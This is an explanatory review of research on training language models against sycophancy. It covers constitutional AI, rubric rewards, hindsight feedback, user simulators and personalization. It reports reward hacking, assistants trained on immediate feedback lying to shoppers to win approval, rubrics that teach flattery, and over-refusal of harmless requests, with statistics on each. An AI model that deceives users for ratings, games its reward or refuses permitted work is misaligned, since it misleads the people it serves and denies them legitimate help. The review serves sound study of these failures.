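Training on both kinds of objection helped considerably. In nine of the 16 cases, models resisted pressure better and accepted both kinds of note more often. For Llama 3.1 on obscure facts, capitulation fell by 46.9 points and acceptance of reference notes rose by 13.5 points. Qwen3, which had initially capitulated least, improved on all three measures for only one dataset.

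The notes in this test always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would get a perfect score. Some of the drop in "rational updating" may therefore have been a drop in deference to anything that looks like a source. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to include notes with false evidence or invalid proofs, which a discerning model should reject.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because the two behaviours share internal mechanisms. In the misconceptions test, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. The average activation changes from the two kinds of message also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84 (1 means identical directions).

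As a remedy, they propose removing the part that the two directions share, then steering the model's activations along what remains, without further training. They tried 36 combinations of model, location and goal. Steering increased acceptance of both kinds of note without increasing capitulation in five combinations before they removed the shared part, and in ten afterwards.

The gains were small, and the researchers call this work preliminary. In Llama 3.1's best result, capitulation fell by 9.4 points, and acceptance rose by 4.5 points for reference notes and 1.5 points for users' opinions. The test had only 120 questions, so these changes amount to about five fewer capitulations, three more corrections from reference notes and one more from a user's opinion.

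## Training trials with written rules and AI judges

A developer can also write down what a good reply should do and have a model judge replies against that standard. The model's judgments then replace or supplement the choices of human raters.

### Constitutional AI

The crowdworkers in Anthropic's first RLHF project often rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages, and the resulting assistant gave canned answers such as "I can't answer that". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that declined harmful requests but explained why. They replaced human judgements of harmlessness with 16 written principles.

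An assistant trained only to be helpful replied to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized its reply according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, repeating this four times. In one example, the assistant recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and its revision advised against the break-in as an invasion of privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful replies.

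The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of replies, and another model picked the one that better fit a principle, such as what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. Human choices therefore still determined what counted as helpful, and a preference for agreement would most likely enter through them.

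The new assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But the crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The workers whose choices trained the older assistant were not, so some of the improvement may come from the change in the judging standard.

Too much training produced reward hacking. Some replies became overly harsh, while others included "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to almost any provocative prompt. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and limiting the judge's confidence both seemed to help. When the judge reasoned step by step, it nearly always assigned a probability close to 100% to the reply it chose. The researchers capped this probability at 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference implies a reward gap of 0.41,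 compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference.

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training labels, but the assistant never learns the principles' text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the rules themselves:

1. OpenAI trains the model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety policy in the model's instructions and has the model reason about a request before replying.
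3. A judge with access to the policy filters the results.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and replies, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
5. Reinforcement learning with the same judge improves the reasoning further.

In one example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take payments that the police can't trace. OpenAI's o1 model decodes the message, identifies its purpose, recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing and refuses.

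OpenAI reports that o1 avoided harmful replies better than GPT-4o and answered more harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the method's contribution. Some unsafe behaviour survives the training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model.

### A rubric for one message

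General principles can't specify what a reply to a particular question should contain. A rubric can, because it lists criteria written for that one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using reference answers as a guide. A judge model decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

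$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours of treatment for severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the rubric, slightly shortened, to three invented replies. Reply A recommends all 780 mEq, B is only "About 150 mEq", and C recommends 150 mEq and explains why.

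| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then lowers the dose | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Links the base deficit to severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No | No |
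| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.36** | **0.94** |

Gunjal and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. For these three replies, the results are −0.77, −0.64 and +1.41, so training makes C more probable and the other two less so. (The real experiments sampled 16 replies per prompt.)

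The dangerous reply scores almost as well as the short correct one, because most of the criteria reward explanation. Someone reading the rubric can spot this and give the dose criterion more weight, which would be much harder with a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons.

A rubric can also contain the user's mistakes. In another published example, the user asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The rubric rewards explaining what immulcifiers do, and none of its criteria rewards asking what the user meant. It does penalize replies that repeat another error in the question, which is applying a constant for ionic compounds to boric acid, a covalent compound.

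The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
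| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric format and the reference answer each raised the score by about 8 points on its own over the judge's overall rating, and the two together raised it by 12. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them.

In a separate comparison, removing the criteria that describe pitfalls made no difference to the score. That is discouraging for a developer who hopes to prevent sycophancy by adding "does not endorse the user's false belief" to every rubric. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that AI-written pitfall criteria may be too vague to catch the mistakes a model actually makes.

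Rubrics can also supplement RLVR, where a program checks only the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites evidence that combining the two kinds of reward works better than either alone.

### Over-refusal as a test of context sensitivity

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which a model may refuse because of the word "kill", even though the question is about a video game. Making the model more willing to comply in general isn't enough to fix this, because it must still refuse to explain how to kill a real person.

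Two benchmarks test for over-refusal. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look risky. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on both. These are some of their OR-Bench results:

| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Gives harmful replies to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
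| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

On XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of harmless prompts and Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.44%. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about leading assistants.

The two failure rates were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, but Airavata clearly refuses often without being safe, and Qwen2.5 avoids both failures. The two AI judges that graded the replies mostly agreed about refusals but often disagreed about harm, so the right-hand column is less reliable.

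When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to give a response that might seem discriminatory. The related model Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Models like these respond to the mention of a group regardless of what the user says about it.

Newer models generally do better, though companies rarely publish comparable scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But it also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses more harmless ones too, so the trade-off can still appear between versions. Retraining can't remove every unnecessary refusal, because separate classifiers may also block requests. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers used with Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless uses.

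Refusals can also depend on earlier turns. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes a language lesson in which a model follows several instructions and then refuses a safe one.

### OpenAI's move to safe completions

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers show how easily this can fail. A user asked o3 for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave full specifications when the request was worded like an engineering problem, but refused when the same request was worded more bluntly.

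For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the standard to whether the reply itself would help someone do harm. Fine-tuning teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one judge scores the reply's safety $s$ against a written policy and another scores its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

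$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose dangerous instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If OpenAI had added them instead, the reward for the dangerous instructions would have been 1, almost as high as the refusal's 1.1.

The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative. If the policy treated a timetable for 8 grams of paracetamol a day as unsafe, the best reply would correct the dose and offer a safe timetable. But the safety score doesn't penalize flattery that breaks no rule. If a user wants praise for a bad poem, giving it doesn't lower the safety score, so the reward depends entirely on how the helpfulness judge scores flattery.

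Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and kept safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

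In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This increase is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives up to 3. The gain was small on harmless requests, where a reduction in over-refusal would show up.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the AI graders. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%.

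Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A legitimate user may still get less help. GPT-5 withheld the figures for the pyrotechnic charge and pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data. This is safer, but a licensed technician would have got more from o3. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents such answers as a way to remain useful when the user's purpose is unclear. Asking about the purpose would help only if the model could trust the answer.

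By September 2026, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on difficult safety prompts mainly measured the share of safe completions. OpenAI also checks for over-refusal and reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. Astra's training includes stricter limits for users known or predicted to be under 18, and a more cautious boundary for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The same question can therefore get different replies by design. An adult misidentified as a teenager may get a refusal with no apparent cause in the message.

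Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing the decision to refuse.

### When a rubric rewards agreement

Written standards can also reintroduce pressure on a model to agree with users. In a training experiment for *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 names of values and value groups from a study of real AI conversations. They chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that sound desirable but might lead a judge to prefer sycophantic replies.

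Claude Opus wrote a rubric emphasizing each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics plainly rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favoured replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a "suppressed" rubric that favoured its opposite, such as a willingness to disagree.

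The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics, and one more copy with a neutral judge. They took prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena but did not use the human choices. For each prompt, GPT-OSS-120B scored eight newly generated replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers used GRPO to update the copy being trained based on those scores.

After 1,000 steps, the grader from the preference-data audit found these rates of inappropriate agreement on the team's test messages:

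| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasized | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

The emphasized rubric led to more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed one for all 20 values. The average gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest gap, 5.98 points. This training used no human preference labels, so pressure to agree can arise without raters who like agreement, although the judge may have learned that preference in its own training.

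The average effect is small, and the researchers chose the values because they expected an effect. They also trained only one small model, apparently once per rubric, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the individual gaps. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any single result.

When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. Emphasizing clinical precision or intellectual objectivity reduced inappropriate agreement. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric's content can increase or reduce such agreement, but not how often developers' rubrics increase it.

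Context-awareness was one of the random values that increased inappropriate agreement. Its rubric rewards replies that adapt "tone, framing, and content" to the user's "evident worldview and circumstances". This wording treats a user's opinions and illness alike. A safer criterion would reward suitable tone and detail, and allow different factual advice only when the user's circumstances justify it.

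The suppressed rubrics lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point on average compared with the neutral judge, even though several of them explicitly told the judge to reward corrections. A model with 3 billion parameters may not know which claims are wrong, or the training may have been too short, since the gap was still growing when it ended.

### What the written standard leaves to the judge

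A developer could find and delete the problematic wording about users who are "factually wrong" before training starts. Developers can't do this with tens of thousands of preference labels, because nobody can read that many and summarize their combined effect. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave this as one reason for using written principles. A rubric also records which criterion a reply failed, and a developer can change the rubric without collecting new comparisons. Outsiders benefit only if the company publishes its rules.

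A criterion such as "corrects the user's mistake" requires the judge to detect the mistake. If the judge also treats 8 grams of paracetamol as safe, it will pass a reply that agrees with the user. A criterion that includes the 4-gram limit avoids this problem, but its writer has to know the limit, and writing such criteria for every prompt takes a lot of work. Gunjal and colleagues found that applying the same generic criteria to every prompt worked less well than using prompt-specific ones.

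The judge may also decide how to balance the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, instead of adding up scores with fixed weights. This makes the reward harder to inspect, because nobody can see how much weight the judge gave to a wrong dose in an otherwise warm and thorough reply. AI judges also have biases, and those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested mostly preferred flattery.

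Replacing the judge with a program would remove this discretion, but only for answers that a program can check. Even with such checks, OLMo 3 became more inclined to agree with users' opinions during RLVR. To find out whether a rubric has the intended effect, a developer has to test the trained model both on users who are right and on users who are wrong.

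## Training trials that reward whole conversations and individual preferences

The rubric trials scored one reply at a time, by a standard that didn't vary with the person asking. But the value of a clarifying question depends on what happens after the user answers it, and people want different things from the same request. Other researchers have therefore let the conversation continue before scoring a reply, or fitted the reward to one person's preferences.

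### Questions that pay off later

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the questions that proved useful. They paired everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, with profiles of invented people. GPT-4, which could see the profile, wrote an ideal answer for each of 25,500 pairs. Without access to the profile, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then questioned another model playing the person. From ten such conversations, each with up to three rounds of questions, they kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable and fine-tuned the Mistral model on it.

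After two cycles of this, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on its final answers. Dou and Liu (2025) point out in *TO-GATE* that the method learns only from the best conversation. They used DPO to contrast the best conversation with the worst, and report a 9.32% improvement.

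Zhang and colleagues also base their preference labels for clarifying questions on the replies that follow. Several simulated users ask the same question, each with a different answer in mind, and the clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Direct answers are scored the same way and win ties, which discourages needless questions.

On a 100-point measure of how well the final answers matched the expected ones, Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it answered directly and 31.5 after supervised fine-tuning on clarifying questions. Further training with an ordinary single-turn reward model left the score at 30.9, while training with the new labels raised it to 36.5.

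Some of this gain may come from the simulated user, GPT-4, which had access to the right answer when it responded to the clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues discarded responses that contained the answer, but hints could remain. Such hints might explain why asking also raised the score from 31 to 43 on unambiguous questions, where there was little to clarify.

Teaching the model when to ask for clarification was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time, but its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time. Choosing at random at the same rate would have matched them 52.1% of the time.

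### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied look-ahead to longer tasks, such as writing an article with someone. For a reply $m$, a conversation so far $h$ and a user's goal $g$, the reward is the expected score of the whole conversation that follows:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation} \mid g)\big]$$

$$R^* = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge's rating}$$

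Task success compares the final product with a reference, such as the original article. The second term penalizes long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The third term is an AI judge's rating of engagement from 0 to 1.

To estimate the expectation, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user for a few more turns. It is given the goal and imitates the style of the user's earlier messages. Looking two turns ahead balanced quality and cost well.

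In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. In reply A, the model gives code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not ask for. In reply B, the model asks about such choices before writing any code. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A because it looked more complete. A test of the code gave both replies zero, since A's code was wrong and B had none. Only the look-ahead reward scored B clearly higher.

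Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model instructed to ask questions. They report average improvements of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. The 18.5% is relative to low starting scores. The best all-round version gained 1.8 points on documents, 2 on code and 4 on mathematics, where it still solved only 16.5% of the problems. The interactivity figure comes from an AI judge's ratings of engagement, which the training directly rewarded.

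The better evidence comes from a study in which 201 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. About 57% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original. Instructing an assistant to ask questions was a poor substitute for training it, because the instructed assistant often asked unnecessary ones, and people took longer with it than with either of the others.

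One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". This shows that some users notice and dislike agreement, but the study didn't measure how often any assistant agreed with a false claim.

CollabLLM also asked more clarifying questions on a reading test it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

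This reward encourages the model to obtain missing information, but it does not measure whether the user's goal is sound. If a user wants a week's timetable for taking 8 grams of paracetamol a day, a conversation that produces the timetable counts as a success. The reward would favour correcting the dose only if the reference included the 4-gram daily limit.

### Feedback after the consequences

Looking a few turns ahead doesn't help if the user is still misinformed but satisfied when the conversation ends. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore moved the feedback to after the user has acted on the advice.

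The main setting is an online shop where the assistant can see the features of three products and the shopper can't. Suppose the shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three has it. If the assistant claims that one does, the shopper is pleased and buys it. With ordinary feedback, the rater gives a rating at this point. In RLHS, the rater first learns from a language model's simulation of the purchase whether the television has 8K resolution.

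Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U$ the benefit the user can expect from what they do next. The two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s,z)]$$

In the first, the user's beliefs $b$ fill in the unknown facts, and the assistant can change those beliefs by lying. In the second, the facts come from a separate world model $P_W$, which does not take the conversation as input. The assistant can still influence what the user buys, but it gains nothing by making a bad purchase sound good.

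Suppose the assistant lies about the resolution 20% of the time. The lie gets a rating of 4.5 right after the conversation and 1 after delivery, while an honest answer gets 3.5 both times. With these ratings as rewards and an optimization strength of 1, training on immediate feedback raises the rate of lying to 40%, while training on hindsight feedback lowers it to 2%.

Something similar happened in the experiments. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the shopper's actual benefit fell below zero, meaning that buying nothing would have been better. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two Llama 3 8B assistants:

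| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for developers because people rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so an A/B test of immediate satisfaction would have missed the difference.

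Llama 3.1 70B supplied the feedback for both assistants, so the first column shows the effect of simulated approval, which may be cruder than approval from real people. The shoppers read prepared replies and weren't spending their own money. Those who didn't buy anything received no further information, so they wouldn't have known to blame an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a purchase.

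Hindsight feedback reduced ordinary sycophancy less. On a benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the immediate-feedback model 0.700 and the hindsight model 0.667. A buyer discovers a false claim about a television when the set arrives, but many false beliefs have no later event that exposes them. Also, if the world model treated 8 grams of paracetamol as safe, the simulated user would feel fine the next day, and the feedback would favour the reply that agreed with the user.

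### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

All of these methods need a model to simulate the user, usually a chat assistant told to role-play. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a role-playing model, and another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of real conversations from WildChat.

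They then had 283 people write texts with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. AI judges also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of real requests.

| Comparison | Wins with people | Wins on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against original | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against original | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 63.9% |

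Training with the role-player made no detectable difference to real people, although it raised the assistant's score in conversations with the role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, its score rose only from 60.9 to 72.9, while the other assistant reached 82.5. Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to role-players being too cooperative and predictable. Real users withhold information, phrase things ambiguously and get frustrated.

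Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help significantly, but fine-tuning a larger simulator on human messages raised the win rate against the original assistant on WildBench from 68% to 75%.

CollabLLM trained with a role-player and still did well with people, so role-players can be useful. It started from a larger model than Suh and colleagues used, and its reward included a comparison with a reference answer, whereas theirs relied entirely on AI judges. Either difference could explain its better result.

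Another problem arises when the same model guides training and scores the result. In Baruch, Butman and colleagues' *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), GPT-3.5 played patients who wanted to stop smoking or lose weight, chose the better counselling replies during training, and scored the finished counsellor. The researchers report that looking five steps ahead gave the highest and most stable scores, but those scores could reflect training on GPT-3.5's choices rather than better counselling.

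Simulated users also tend to be too alike. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, tried to fix this by improving the simulator's description of each person. They used the description to simulate a real person's conversation, compared the result with the original, and rewrote the description to cover what the simulation missed. Ten rounds of this raised an AI judge's rating of fidelity from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10, which still leaves the simulated people far from the originals.

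The simulated user's reaction to being corrected matters most for preventing unwarranted agreement. If the simulated user politely accepts every correction, honesty will be easy in training, and the assistant may never learn to deal with someone who insists on 8 grams. A more realistic user may resent corrections, and rewarding the assistant for that user's satisfaction could discourage it from making them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes 2026 work on simulators that rate each of the assistant's turns from the user's point of view. Making those ratings more realistic could also make them more favourable to flattery.

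### A reward for each user

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward to everyone, so preferences that raters never state become hidden context. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer that context from a few of a person's choices. An encoder turns the choices into a probability distribution over a user variable $z$, and the reward model scores a reply using both the text and $z$. For a person $h$ whose known choices are $D_h$, training maximizes

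$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log p(\text{choice} \mid y_1, y_2, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards values of $z$ that predict the person's choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard starting distribution $p(z)$ unless the choices justify moving away from it. The method needs only a record of which comparisons came from the same person, not a profile.

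Suppose Ana picks the detailed reply nine times in ten, and Ben picks the concise one nine times in ten. When their choices are pooled, they split evenly, and the reward model learns no preference. A new user is equally likely to choose like Ana or like Ben. After they pick one detailed reply, the chance that they resemble Ana is 90%. After two, it is about 99%, and the model can predict an 89% chance that their next choice will also be detailed.

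Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models predicted preferences 10–25% better than existing methods on language datasets. The method can also choose the comparisons that reveal most about a new user, so it needs fewer of them. They had to limit the size of the rewards, because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, and without a common scale some users' rewards could dominate training. The policies they trained controlled simulated robots, so the language results don't show how an assistant would behave after training on these rewards.

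The obvious objection is that $z$ can represent a taste for agreement as easily as a taste for detail. Suppose 60% of users choose a correction over an agreeing reply 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time. The assistant starts out agreeing with false claims 30% of the time. At optimization strength 1, its rate of false agreement becomes:

| Users | One reward for everyone | One reward per user |
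|---|---|---|
| Usually prefer correction | 25% | 10% |
| Usually prefer agreement | 25% | 63% |
| All users | 25% | 31% |

Pooling users' preferences protects people who like agreement, because other users outvote them. Personalization removes that protection, so the people most likely to want agreement get the most of it. Similarly, the assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to single out gullible users.

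A developer could infer $z$ only from comparisons about style, where either choice is harmless. That would probably help, but people who like warm, reassuring replies may also like agreement, and the reward model could learn that connection from other users.

### Learning from what users say next

Few users will fill in comparisons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that only 1–3% of users even click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But when users continue a conversation, their next message often shows what they thought of the last reply.

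In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on this signal. They had a language model sort users' next messages in WildChat into five levels of satisfaction. The messages below are invented replies to an assistant that has just corrected the 8-gram claim.

| Level | Possible next message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "Useless. Forget it." | 1 |
| Error correction | "No, it's 8 grams." | 2 |
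| Neutral or unclear | "Now write me a poem." | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "Does it matter if I've been drinking?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, I had no idea." | 4 |

In a first sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% contained no clear verdict, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers got more usable data by counting relevant follow-up questions as positive, and ended up with 186,000 labelled replies. The reward model estimates the probabilities that a reply's score exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.8.

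The signal contains real information about quality. On a set of hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, the larger WildReward model picked the right one 69.7% of the time, and the best of eight conventional reward models managed 62.8%. People do complain about long, wrong answers. (On another standard benchmark, WildReward did worse than most of the others.)

Users also complain about correct replies, and Peng and colleagues noticed that they often do so when a model rightly declines a dangerous request. Another model checked the labels and fixed 572 that were wrong for this reason, about 0.3% of the data. When the researchers trained without this check, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. But the check also lowered accuracy at preferring a helpful reply when the request was harmless, from 97% to 72%.

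A few hundred bad labels evidently made an enormous difference, and the check covers only refusals. A user who rejects a correct dose also produces a bad label, as does one who thanks the assistant for an 8-gram timetable. Correcting these labels would require a model that can identify the right answer. Peng and colleagues' benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and safety, so they don't show whether WildReward learned to favour agreement.

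*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* takes another approach, which doesn't use a reward model. After the user's next message, the model recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its reply had it already seen that message. Training then shifts each word's original probability in the same direction. A model that would give in when a user says "No, it's 8 grams" could therefore learn to give that dose before anyone objects.

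The next message can also update a separate record of each user. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the language model unchanged and learns which of a user's saved preferences to show it, such as "when coding, include type hints". Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" in the next message count against the preferences just used, and "thanks" counts in their favour. With simulated users, this reduced user effort more than it improved the results. The system's narrow scope is an advantage, because learning to retrieve someone's formatting rules is less dangerous than learning to share their beliefs. However, only 38% of the preferences it extracted and saved in a test were genuine.

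*Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. Under this rule, a user's thanks for advice on a paracetamol dose would not count, because the user can't check the advice. The paper also notes that people may be polite even as they give up, whereas politeness doesn't affect actions such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. These actions provide a real-world version of the feedback from RLHS's simulated delivery, but the feedback arrives late and only for advice that leads to such actions.

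### Personalization and sycophancy measured together

Several studies have measured both, but they did so by adding personal information to the prompt of an already trained model. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personalized and generic prompts on exam questions where the user stated a wrong answer. Eight of the nine models agreed with the user about equally often in both conditions. The ninth, Mistral Small, agreed 57% of the time with personalized prompts and 68% of the time with generic ones. In open-ended conversations, however, personalization increased emotional validation and indirect language.

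This seems to conflict with *From Preference Data to Personalization*, where a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model. But the profiles in that paper matched the claims, whereas a profile has little to do with the answer to an exam question.

Newer benchmarks treat agreement with the user as one way personalization can fail. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant with stored memories accepts a false fact, confirms a memory it never stored, or always sides with the user in a moral dispute. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of side effects.

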